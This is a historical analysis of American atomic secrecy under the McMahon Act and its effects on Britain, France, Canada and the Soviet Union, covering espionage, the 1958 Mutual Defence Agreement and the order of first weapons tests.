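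The four-year difference between the CIA's most probable date and the test was due partly to the CIA's own errors, and not only to spying. Its analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could mine. They also believed that export controls were keeping essential equipment from Soviet plants. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of it. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore, and kept their forecast.

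The agency did notice signs of Soviet delay. Hillenkoetter's July 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reports that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The analysts knew the project was in trouble but overestimated the resulting delay. Groves made a similar error. According to Gordin, he correctly identified uranium and heavy industry as the main obstacles but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to overcome them. Groves also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about it than other forecasters.

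### The case that allies leak

The best argument for keeping secrets from Britain is that so many of them reached Moscow through British employees, including Nunn May and Fuchs. Donald Maclean, one of the Cambridge spies, was a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, where he handled atomic policy. When the United States shared a secret with Britain, it had to trust Britain's checks on its own staff, and one bad appointment could give Moscow access to American work even if the British government was loyal.

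Sharing secrets with Britain remained risky after the Act. In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test. Washington secretly consulted London, and British aircraft collected more samples. Burr reports that spies at the British embassy told Moscow how the Americans had detected the test, though Maclean had already left the embassy by then.

But Hall and Greenglass were Americans who didn't need the British partnership to get into Los Alamos. If the United States had kept the British out in 1943, as Conant wanted, Moscow would still have had Hall's description of the plutonium bomb. It would not have had the one from Fuchs, a senior theorist who knew far more than Hall, a junior physicist. Excluding Britain during the war might therefore have slowed the Soviet Union somewhat, but the Manhattan Project would also have lost the work that British scientists,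 including Fuchs, did at Los Alamos.

The Act could do little about the knowledge Fuchs had already brought back to Britain. In 1947, while working at Harwell, he met his new Soviet contact, Alexander Feklisov, in a London pub. He could still tell Feklisov what he remembered of Los Alamos and what Britain was doing. But he could not easily pass on anything the Americans had learned since he left, because they were no longer telling the British much. If full collaboration had continued, Fuchs would probably have seen some of this newer work, which is the strongest argument that cutting off Britain kept something from Moscow.

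It is uncertain how much that would have helped the Soviets build their first bomb. Khariton was already copying the Nagasaki design, so news of American improvements might have been more useful for later weapons. Operating records from Hanford could have helped more, since the Soviet plutonium reactor ran into serious trouble in its first year. If the Act delayed the first Soviet test at all, it most likely did so by keeping such industrial experience secret. No estimate exists of how long any delay was. After the test, the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

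### The hydrogen bomb

Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb is easier to assess, because the Americans found a working design after the Act took effect. Fuchs had attended a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on an earlier design called the Super. In 1948 he gave Moscow an account of the Super as it stood in 1946, which shows how little the Act could do to protect secrets that people already knew.

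The Super did not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes a secret history of the American programme that Bethe wrote in 1952. Bethe argued that calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. He wrote that if the Russians had started a programme from what Fuchs told them, "it must have led to the same failure". Fuchs could not have corrected his report, because he confessed in January 1950, before the Americans finished those calculations.

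Soviet experience supports Bethe. After Fuchs's report arrived, the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence, but a group under the physicist Igor Tamm did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, proposed the design that the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Its yield was 400 kilotons, much less than the ten megatons of Mike, the device the United States had tested in November 1952.

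The Soviet Union tested its own equivalent of Teller and Ulam's design in November 1955, three years after Mike. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that Soviet scientists might have learned the essential idea by analysing radioactive debris from Mike, and Bethe told them this was possible. Documents released later are evidence against this. Soviet officials were not sure that Mike had been a thermonuclear explosion. Holloway also told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History about a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote shortly before the 1955 test. The scientists wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, but that the size of American explosions suggested they had.

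The United States therefore seems to have kept Moscow from learning its most important post-war weapons secret, but the Soviet Union still developed a hydrogen bomb. Bethe had thought the American discovery so accidental that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Russians followed a similar course, yet they reached the same principle within a few years.

Excluding Britain probably did little to keep the hydrogen bomb design secret. Teller and Ulam had their idea in early 1951, when Fuchs was already in a British prison, and Maclean fled to Moscow that May. Other spies in Britain might have been able to betray the design, but Fuchs and Maclean, the two most often cited as reasons to distrust Britain, would have had almost no chance.

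## Why did the United States resume sharing with Britain but not with France?

The United States began sharing some atomic information with Britain again in January 1948, seventeen months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, when Britain had uranium to trade. Congress allowed more sharing in 1951, 1954 and 1958, but only a country that already had nuclear weapons could receive American designs. Britain had its own weapons by 1958, and on 3 July of that year the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange weapon designs. France tested a bomb nineteen months later and never obtained a comparable treaty.

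### Uranium and the modus vivendi

Britain had unused uranium to bargain with. By the end of 1947 the Combined Development Trust, the joint buying agency, had 1,900 tons of ore stored at Springfields in Lancashire, in addition to the ore already allotted to Britain. The American plants needed the stored ore.

American officials also wanted to end Britain's right under the Quebec Agreement to consent to any use of the bomb. Leading members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress, learned of that right in 1947 and objected strongly.

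On 7 January 1948 the American, British and Canadian governments adopted a working arrangement known as the modus vivendi. It ended the wartime agreements, including Britain's say over the use of the bomb. The United States received the Congo's entire uranium output for 1948 and 1949, and could draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. In return, the three countries would exchange technical information in nine fields, including health and safety and low-power research reactors, but not weapons. The Act had not changed, so American officials had to justify each exchange as benefiting the United States.

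Britain gave up ore it could not yet use and a veto it could hardly have enforced in a war. It was also freed from the clause in the Quebec Agreement that let the American president decide what commercial benefits it could have. But ore was Britain's strongest bargaining asset, and Britain got very little for it. Britain received useful advice from Walter Zinn about the Windscale graphite through this exchange, but Penney's weapons team received nothing.

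### The proposal to merge the programmes

The ore arrangement ran only to the end of 1949, so the governments had to negotiate again that year. The Americans proposed something close to a single programme. They would make atomic bombs available for British use if Britain curtailed its own bomb project. Britain would store only the components that war plans required, and the rest would stay in the United States and Canada.

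Britain refused an American offer that would have given it atomic weapons well before its own target date of late 1952. It argued that depending on others for such a weapon was not "compatible with our status as a first-class power", and offered instead to limit its programme in exchange for some American bombs.

The talks were already in difficulty before the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who usually gets the blame for their failure. Britain had rejected the American terms, and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg opposed the British ones. The proposal failed after British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, which made it much harder for anyone in Washington to argue for a compromise. Donald Maclean's flight to Moscow in 1951 made compromise harder still, because he had sat on the Combined Policy Committee.

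This distrust lasted. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* instructed officials to assume that the rate at which atomic information leaked from allies to the Soviet Union "would be very high".

### The amendments of 1951 and 1954

Congress made its first exception to the Act in October 1951. The commission could now give another country restricted data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissile material, but nothing about designing or making weapons. The president had to find that each arrangement would substantially promote American security, and the Joint Committee had to receive thirty days' notice. In principle, the commission could now tell a British engineer how Hanford worked, which the Act had made a crime in 1946, but by then Britain had both Windscale piles running.

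President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. He obtained a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954, which continued to allow the exchange of industrial data and also allowed the exchange of military data. The Defense Department could give an ally, or an alliance such as NATO, the restricted data it needed to make defence plans, to train people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, and to judge what an enemy could do with its own. The department could not reveal important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components. An ally could therefore learn an American bomb's size, weight and power, but not how its core worked.

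Britain and the United States signed an agreement under the new law in June 1955. The agreement made Project E possible, a plan to arm RAF bombers with American bombs that Eisenhower and Churchill had discussed in Bermuda in December 1953. The RAF needed to know a bomb's weight and dimensions to fit it into an aircraft, and how it fell to aim it, all of which had been restricted data until 1954.

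### Did military cooperation continue under the Act?

*Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* (Ball, 1995) argues that the armed services, above all the two air forces, kept the nuclear relationship going between 1946 and 1958. Senior officers mainly handled the delivery of the weapons and the planning for their use, and they got on well. Ball traces the nuclear side of talks at the Pentagon in October 1947 and of Churchill's visit in January 1952. He also describes the first joint agreement on nuclear targets, which the defence ministers Charles Wilson and Lord Alexander concluded on 12 March 1954. In his account, Plans E and X then equipped the RAF with American atomic and thermonuclear weapons between 1955 and 1958. He concludes that the British force was becoming subordinate to the United States before the two governments argued about missiles.

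The dates support Ball's account of planning, since the targeting agreement came more than five months before Congress relaxed the law. The policy paper on leaks, which the U.S. State Department later published, also restricted information about the use of atomic weapons to military channels, where Ball says the planning took place.

The case is weaker for the weapons themselves. Plans E and X show that the air forces acted quickly once the 1954 law allowed them to, but not how much they could do without that permission. These contacts also didn't help the people building the British bomb, because air marshals had neither the experimental results Penney needed nor the operating experience from Hanford that Hinton needed. Ball's evidence does show that the two air forces kept cooperating on preparations to use atomic bombs after American help with making them stopped in 1946.

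Ball's point about subordination is convincing, although he warns that his account of the two plans rests on "fragmentary evidence" because few records had been released and retired officials would not talk. The Americans kept custody of the bombs they assigned to the RAF, so while Britain had only a few bombs of its own, much of its striking power depended on a decision in Washington. Ball adds that friendly relations between the services made the British too optimistic about nuclear cooperation at first, and later too relaxed about losing their independence.

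### Britain's hydrogen bomb

Britain developed a hydrogen bomb while American law still barred it from receiving any thermonuclear designs. Its scientists tested their first versions over the Pacific in May and June 1957, during the Operation Grapple series. The government presented these tests as a success, but the thermonuclear devices produced far less than the megaton their designers wanted. A later test, Grapple X, achieved the intended result on 8 November 1957.

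The United States had made the tests easier by letting Britain use as a base an island that both countries claimed, but it had not told Britain how to build a hydrogen bomb. Cook's team had therefore worked out the design itself. French scientists did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968.

### Why Congress agreed in 1958

Eisenhower had tried to go further than the 1954 law in June 1956, when he agreed to give Britain technology for nuclear submarine engines. The Joint Committee disputed whether the law allowed it and whether British security was good enough. With a presidential election approaching, he withdrew the offer. Two years later the same committee accepted an agreement that covered both submarine engines and weapon designs.

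The wish to repair relations after the Suez crisis explains little of this change. Eisenhower proposed basing American missiles in Britain when he met the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in Bermuda in March 1957. The British government presented the deal as proof that the quarrel was over, but the two sides had discussed it before Suez. The obstacle to sharing designs was Congress, which had not quarrelled with Britain.

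Many Americans had assumed that their country led the Soviet Union in every important technology until the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Six days later Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to propose that the two countries pool their resources, and he flew to Washington on 25 October. Eisenhower declared the countries "interdependent" and promised to ask Congress to amend the Act. He had wanted to amend it for years, and Sputnik mattered mainly because it gave him an argument that Congress would listen to. Keeping secrets from Britain in case they leaked to Moscow seemed less urgent if the Soviet Union was ahead.

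Grapple X probably helped persuade Congress, because Britain now had a hydrogen bomb that it had not got from the United States and something to offer in exchange. It cannot have persuaded Eisenhower, who had made his promise two weeks earlier. Sputnik was launched only five weeks before Grapple X, and both came before the hearings, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Sputnik best explains the timing, and the British weapons explain why Congress was willing to make an exception for Britain.

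NATO planning also played a part, but it was a reason for a broader law. Eisenhower wanted the discretion to cooperate with all of America's NATO allies, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that favouring Britain would cause trouble with the others. Strauss, now the commission's chairman, therefore sent the Joint Committee a bill in January 1958 that was deliberately vague about which countries could benefit. Committee members asked pointed questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and objected to paying $30 a gram for British plutonium that cost $12 to make.

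Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the American nuclear submarine programme, had a more practical motive for sharing. British naval officers were studying his programme, and their questions were slowing his work on submarines for the Polaris missile. So he suggested that the American company Westinghouse sell Britain a complete reactor.

### The "substantial progress" rule

Eisenhower signed the amended law on 2 July 1958. It let the commission exchange restricted data on weapon design with another country for the first time, but Congress attached conditions, which are now in section 2164 of the U.S. Code. The ally must already have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and the data must be necessary to improve its ability to design, develop or make them. The ally must also be contributing substantially to the common defence, and the president must find that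 the exchange will promote American security without unreasonable risk.

The law applied the condition to only some kinds of sharing. An ally with no bomb could receive data on military reactors, and the law removed the old bar on revealing design information for purposes such as training and defence planning. But Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico had the condition extended to the non-nuclear parts of weapons, because he feared that the United States would otherwise hand out a "do-it-yourself" bomb kit. The Federation of American Scientists' *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), a newsletter published the following week, reports that senators agreed during the debate that only Britain qualified. Some of them complained that a later administration might interpret such a loose phrase generously, so Congress gave itself sixty days to block any agreement.

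The Joint Committee's report on the bill required an ally to have done more than test a few bombs. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and to have its own laboratories, factories and test site with trained staff. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* refers readers to that report for the meaning of the phrase.

Congress wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The scientists' federation had warned that the original bill might spread them, but it accepted sharing with Britain as a special case. Giving American designs to an ally that already had a working weapons industry would not create another nuclear power.

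The rule nevertheless rewarded allies for building their own bombs, which the United States did not want them to do. An ally would get no design information before it had built a bomb but might get a great deal once it had built several, so any ally that wanted American designs had a reason to start its own programme.

This incentive was probably weak in practice. An ally had to pay for almost everything itself before it qualified, and it could not be sure that a president would then approve the exchange. France is the obvious case to examine, but Gaillard had ordered the first French test in April 1958, before the bill passed. De Gaulle wanted a force that did not depend on the United States, so he is unlikely to have built one to qualify for American help. It is easier to argue that the rule gave France no reason to stop.

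### What Britain gained

The Mutual Defence Agreement took effect on 4 August 1958. It let the two governments exchange classified information on weapon design and manufacture, military reactors, defence plans and enemy capabilities. It also provided for Britain to buy one complete submarine engine and ten years' fuel.

At first the Americans intended to discuss only weapons similar to those Britain already had, which would have withheld most thermonuclear information. But when the delegations met in Washington on 27 and 28 August, the Americans described nine designs, including thermonuclear ones, and the British described seven. Penney and Cook attended for Britain, and Edward Teller for the United States. The Americans were so interested in one British design that Cook changed his test programme to fire it. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected the exchange to be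 "all give". The commission told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States.

After a second meeting in September, the British weapons scientist John Corner estimated that his colleagues had gained two years of knowledge. Britain also saved money by adapting an American warhead, the W28, for its own bombers. The adapted warhead was much lighter than the British one it replaced and used fissile material more efficiently. A bomb with the new warhead cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier version.

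An amendment in May 1959 allowed the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts and of fissile material. By 1979 Britain had sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Much of the uranium fuelled submarines, the first of which, HMS *Dreadnought*, used an American reactor. From 1962 Britain also tested its weapons underground in Nevada.

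### What Britain accepted in return

Britain lacked the resources to produce a full range of weapons, so it came to rely on American ones. The Thor missiles that the United States supplied from 1958 had two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American, so neither government could launch them without the other.

That system also troubled the Joint Committee. Officials had assured Congress in 1958 that American forces would keep custody of all nuclear warheads. Ramey, who worked for the committee, pointed out that fitting an American warhead to a British missile left the United States with joint custody at most. The Defense Department did not officially tell the committee about the arrangement until the committee asked.

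Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962. Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell him Polaris instead, and since then British submarines have carried American missiles with British warheads. British testing in Nevada ended in 1992 because President George H. W. Bush stopped American tests there.

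Britain also lost some freedom to deal with other countries. In 1974 the CIA noted that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology derived from American technology, and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. This restriction extended the limits that had already led Britain to refuse to help France with enrichment in the 1950s.

Macmillan called the agreement "the Great Prize", and no later British government has tried to leave it. When it came up for renewal in 2004, President George W. Bush told Congress that it was in the American interest to keep helping Britain maintain "a credible nuclear force", as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. In November 2024 the two governments extended the agreement indefinitely.

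### France and the 1958 law

France received some help under the parts of the law that did not require the recipient to have a bomb. In May 1959, the same month Britain gained access to weapon parts and material, the United States agreed to sell France up to 440 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years. France could use the uranium only to fuel a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. The agreement did not include the reactor, which France had to design.

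According to the Wilson Center's account, Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear weapons technology with France, but the law prevented him. Some of his own officials were glad of this, and Dulles had wanted to "drag their feet" on French requests. Proposals in 1960 to loosen the law for France met opposition. France had tested a bomb by then, but one bomb did not meet the Joint Committee's standard.

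In 1961 the Kennedy administration signed an agreement with France to exchange classified information on training, military planning, protection against nuclear weapons and the operation of delivery systems. The law did not require an ally to have made progress on nuclear weapons before receiving information on these subjects. Kennedy justified the agreement as a way to improve planning within NATO. In December 1962 he also offered de Gaulle Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's. De Gaulle declined, since France had neither submarines to carry them nor a warhead that would fit. Britain could use the missiles because it already had access to American warhead designs.

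As the French arsenal grew, the rule became less important than American policy. By the mid-1960s France had laboratories, factories, test sites and a bomber force, so a president could have argued that it qualified under the rule. But the law also required him to find that sharing would promote American security. NSAM 294, the 1964 directive against helping the French force, took the opposite view. In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's command, and the United States suspended the 1961 agreement.

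The United States therefore excluded France at first because France had no established weapons programme. It later did so because de Gaulle would not place his weapons under the alliance, an obstacle that would have remained even if France had built a bomb earlier.

### Secret help in the 1970s

Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed in 1989 that the United States had been secretly helping the French nuclear force. He had interviewed more than a hundred former officials for his article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. He claimed that the Americans gave "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they were planning and Americans told them whether they were on the wrong track. This would have let the Americans help with warhead design without handing over a design.

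Documents released since then confirm much of the story but change the dates. Ullman's sources placed the start of the programme in 1973, but the Wilson Center's documents show that President Richard Nixon made the basic decision in February 1970, after meeting the French president, Georges Pompidou. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, thought a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

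In March 1971 Nixon approved the first help to France, which Kissinger called "minimal aid". It covered making existing French missiles more reliable but not developing new ones. French engineers would send summaries of their technical problems, and the Americans would reply with advice. Separate talks on preventing nuclear accidents began in June 1972. French officials said the missile advice saved them "time and money". Kissinger kept the programme secret partly because other allies might have asked for the same.

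In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for help with a new generation of missiles and for negative guidance on the trigger of a warhead. Kissinger told him that the Americans could say, "That's the wrong way," and did not think this needed the consent of Congress. Privately, he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him little, because he hoped to use the French to keep Western Europe from uniting against American policy. Relations worsened over the Arab-Israeli war that October, and at the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described Galley's new requests as "essentially dormant". In 1975 Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the Atomic Energy Act stood in the way of negative guidance.

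The American documents show that France asked for negative guidance and that Kissinger was willing to consider it, but not when France received any. There is French evidence that it did. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who succeeded Pompidou in 1974, mentioned the technique in his memoirs. Ullman thought cooperation was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, but few records from that period are available.

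Ullman wrote that the programme had "almost certainly" broken American law. The government denied this and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, told reporters that the exchanges had taken place under the 1961 agreement, which it had revived in 1972 and extended in 1985 to the safety and security of nuclear installations. That is a reasonable defence of the help with missiles and safety, much of which involved no weapon designs, but a poor one of negative guidance, because an expert who rejects one of two possible triggers has disclosed restricted data.

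The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the French defence ministry had confirmed receiving American technical help but insisted that its deterrent remained totally independent. France had more justification than Britain for making that claim because it built its own missiles, submarines and warheads.

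## Did secrecy cost allies more than rivals?

The order of the first tests suggests that American secrecy hurt the wrong countries. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb three years before Britain and more than ten years before France. The argument behind that impression has three premises:

1. A secrecy law takes most from countries that would otherwise have received the information lawfully.
2. A rival would have received little that way, so it depends on spies and its own research.
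3. The law does little to stop spying or foreign research.

If all three are true, a law like the McMahon Act costs allies more than rivals.

### How well the premises hold

Britain depended on lawful exchange. It could get the Hanford operating records, Los Alamos experimental results, uranium oxide and helium it wanted only if the Americans agreed. But the Truman administration was already refusing before Congress passed the Act. Two statements by C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible for atomic energy, show how expectations changed. *Atomic Blast* (1945), published in New Zealand's Evening Post on 15 August, reported him as saying that Britain and Canada could have the full details of the bomb if they asked, but had chosen not to for security reasons. Time's *The Dominion* reported that Howe later told the Canadian House of Commons that nobody in Canada knew how the United States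 made its bombs. He doubted that the Americans would tell Canada unless they thought it really needed to know. Much of what the allies lost was therefore information they had expected to receive. American policy had withheld it before the law did, and the Act made that policy much harder to reverse.

France had no lawful access to American atomic secrets in the 1940s, so the Act deprived it of little. American restrictions hindered France more in the 1960s, when its weapons laboratory wanted to buy commercial computers.

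The premise about rivals fits the first Soviet bomb whether spying or Soviet research contributed more, because neither needed American permission. Historians disagree about how much the spies contributed, and Gregg Herken has given two different answers. Rocky Flats Facts' *The Winning Weapon*, a review of his 1980 history by a former nuclear weapons worker, notes that Herken repeatedly said "too much was made" of Soviet espionage. In Rocky Flats Facts' *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the same reviewer reports that Herken, in a later book, credited the spies with a precise description of the Nagasaki bomb, including the design of its explosive lenses and the exact dimensions of its initiator.

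However, the Soviet Union also used lawful sources, such as the Smyth Report. In their declaration of November 1945, which Canada History reproduces, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King offered to exchange fundamental scientific literature "with any nation that will fully reciprocate". A law that prevents publication can therefore deny information to a rival too.

The claim that secrecy does little to stop rivals is the weakest of the three. The Act could not recover what Fuchs and Hall had passed on in 1945, but the United States does seem to have kept its hydrogen bomb design from Moscow. It also withheld the design from Britain. Soviet scientists tested their equivalent three years after the first American test, and Britain achieved its intended result five years after it. But the Soviet Union had set up two research groups in 1948, while Brown records Churchill recommending a British hydrogen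 bomb only in July 1954, three years and four months before Britain achieved that result. These dates don't suggest that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb slowed Britain more than the Soviet Union.

The Act kept atomic information from the public everywhere and also barred officials from sharing it with allies in confidence. Only the public secrecy clearly hindered Moscow. An exception for Britain and Canada would have left most of Moscow's difficulty in place, though at the risk of more leaks. The argument that secrecy hurt allies more than rivals is therefore stronger against the refusal to make an exception than against secrecy in general.

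### The intervals between tests

The table gives intervals, to the nearest month, from the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and from Truman's signing of the Act on 1 August 1946.

| Country | First fission test | Time after first American test | Time after the Act | First thermonuclear test | From fission to thermonuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | – | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
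| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 3 years 1 month | 12 August 1953 | 3 years 11 months |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7 years 3 months | 6 years 2 months | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14 years 7 months | 13 years 6 months | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19 years 3 months | 18 years 2 months | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

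The first Soviet thermonuclear design was much weaker than the American one, and the first British device fell well short of its intended yield. If we count instead from each country's first atomic test to the Soviet test of November 1955 and the British test of November 1957, the intervals are 6 years 3 months for the Soviet Union and 5 years 1 month for Britain. Britain was faster by this measure, so the ranking depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb.

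The order of the fission tests fits the argument, but the countries did not start at the same time. Stalin made the bomb his top priority in August 1945, nearly seventeen months before British ministers decided to build one. That head start accounts for almost half of the three years between the Soviet and British tests. After these decisions, the Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb and Britain took five years and nine months.

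Espionage could explain the remaining 21 months, since the usual estimate is that spies saved the Soviets one to two years. The Soviet project also employed far more people than the British one, which could explain the gap too. The dates alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Britain also started with unusual knowledge of the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British bomb both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project. Penney and his colleagues still had what they had learned at Los Alamos after the Act passed, so the six years Britain then took do not show how long a country would need without American knowledge.

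Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, writes in an introduction published by the British Academy that the resource burden of France's nuclear force was "almost always several times higher than Britain's". American help probably explains some of the difference, since after 1958 Britain bought American missiles and adapted an American warhead, while France developed its own. If so, exclusion cost France more after it had the bomb than before. But some of that cost came from France's choice to remain independent, since de Gaulle had turned down Polaris missiles.

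China went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country in the table, although it had no access to American information and its alliance with the Soviet Union had broken down before its first test. This makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that such access set the pace. France took three times as long, largely for domestic reasons.

### If the United States had shared everything

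If the United States had kept the Hyde Park promise and answered every British question after 1945, Penney's team would not have had to repeat experiments, and Hinton's engineers could have learned from people who had run Hanford. The time this would have saved Britain is a matter of judgement, though the dates set some limits.

British ministers approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, and construction began 21 months later. American drawings and advice might have shortened that wait, though Britain would still have needed a reactor that suited a small, crowded country. The first Windscale pile started up two years before the British bomb test. The Americans took only about ten months to go from starting their first large plutonium reactor to testing a bomb. Matching that pace would have saved Britain fourteen months, but that is probably too much to expect, because the American site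 at Hanford had more reactors and far more workers.

Britain might have saved one to two years, which would have meant a test in late 1950 or 1951. To test before the Soviet Union, it would have had to save more than three years. Information alone could hardly have saved that much time, though a gift of American plutonium might have. American secrecy therefore delayed the British bomb but probably does not explain why the Soviet bomb came first.

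If the United States had shared more with Britain, Soviet agents such as Fuchs would also have had more to steal. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked in Canada and then with Fuchs at Harwell, defected to the Soviet Union in 1950. Britain and the Soviet Union could both have tested sooner, and it isn't certain that Britain would have gained more.

### If Britain had joined a single programme

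Under the American proposal of 1949, Britain would have had American bombs sooner than its own and could have spent more on conventional forces. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), a blogger's essay, quotes Ball's view that the Americans wanted Britain to spend as little as possible on nuclear weapons so that it could "deploy more useful forms of military power".

A merged programme would have met few of the aims British governments had for a bomb. The Strand Group's *Cabinets and the Bomb* gives Quinlan's list of them: prestige, a seat at the top table, influence with the United States, and a contribution to Western deterrence. Bombs in American custody could have contributed to deterrence, but they might have reduced British influence, because Britain would have had no weapons industry of its own to offer in the 1958 negotiations.

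The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* describes the British bomb as partly an insurance policy in case the United States withdrew its nuclear protection from Western Europe. A weapon that Washington controlled could not provide that insurance. Joining the American programme would have been cheaper and quicker, but it would not have given ministers the independent weapon they wanted.

### Would Britain have built a bomb anyway?

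Evidence that Britain would have built its own bomb without the Act dates from well before 1946. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. By Brown's account, he was unwilling to put Britain at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted that neighbour. A British Academy chronology records that on 28 August 1945 Attlee told his atomic committee that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". He still expected American cooperation at the time. Quinlan, quoted by the History News Network, described the later official arguments for the British force as "a set of rationales to clothe that gut decision".

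Churchill's initial view on returning to office in 1951 suggests that Britain's decision to build a bomb was not quite inevitable. He thought at first that Britain should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the ability to make bombs but not necessarily the bombs themselves. Cherwell talked him out of it. A British government with full access to American designs might have found Churchill's position easier to defend. Automatic Ballpoint quotes the historian John Baylis, who wrote that some officials also wanted a bomb because they hoped proof of British ability would persuade the Americans to resume the wartime partnership. If the partnership had continued, they would not have had that reason to want one.

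Britain would most likely have built its own bomb even if the United States had shared its secrets, since ministers approved the plutonium plants while they still hoped for American help. In that case, secrecy only caused delay and repeated work. Even if American documents had halved the bill for Penney's establishment, the programme's total cost of about £108 million would have fallen by only about 4 per cent. Advice on the factories could have saved more, but Britain would still have had to build them.

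Gustafson, by contrast, writes that the "complete freezing out" of Britain from post-war research led it to start its own project. If he is right, secrecy accounts for nearly all of the £108 million. The estimate of what the Act cost Britain therefore depends mainly on why ministers wanted a bomb, and less on how much engineering knowledge the country lacked.

### Why Canada did not build a bomb

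The Act also cut off Canada, which had its own uranium and the NRX reactor at Chalk River but never built a bomb. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012), Canada also ran a laboratory that extracted plutonium from NRX fuel until 1954.

Howe told the Commons that, with the explosive material Canada was making, "our ordnance people could make a bomb of their own", though he doubted that they would. He may have been overconfident, since Canada had taken no part in weapon design and even Penney's experienced team had found the work difficult. Still, Canada could almost certainly have succeeded with enough money and time. France built a bomb after starting with no weapon designers, and Canada was well ahead of France in reactors.

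Between 1959 and 1964 Canada sent the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, which went into the American weapons programme's stocks. That was enough for about forty such bombs as the one dropped on Nagasaki, which had used about six kilograms. In 1965 the Canadian government restricted all nuclear exports to peaceful uses. The commission calls Canada the first country with significant nuclear capability to reject nuclear weapons.

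Canada chose not to build its own bomb, but it did not reject the protection of American ones. The Wilson Center's *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?* says that Canada helped develop Western nuclear strategy, and compares its governments to Victorians, who avoided mentioning in public what they did eagerly in private. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stationed between 11 and 15 atomic bombs and 43 bombers at Goose Bay in Labrador in the summer of 1950.

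Losing access to American secrets evidently did not force an ally to build its own weapon. Britain had American bombers on its soil, but it built a bomb because its leaders wanted an independent force. The law harmed Canada much less than Britain, because weapon drawings are of little value to a country that does not intend to make a weapon. An ally's loss therefore depended on its own plans as well as on what the Americans withheld.

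### What the United States lost and gained

Secrecy also did some harm to the United States, most clearly in its supply of uranium. *Nuclear Rivals*, Greenberg's (2001) review of Septimus Paul's history of the same name, attributes Britain's strong position to British investors' 30 per cent stake in the company that ran the main mine in the Congo, and to the British government's close relationship with the Belgian one. When Britain threatened in 1946 to end joint buying, the Americans agreed to split the ore equally. Greenberg judges that Britain could not have tested a bomb in 1952 without the stockpile it then built up. If the two governments had also been sharing information, they would probably have left less ore idle in Britain while American plants ran short.

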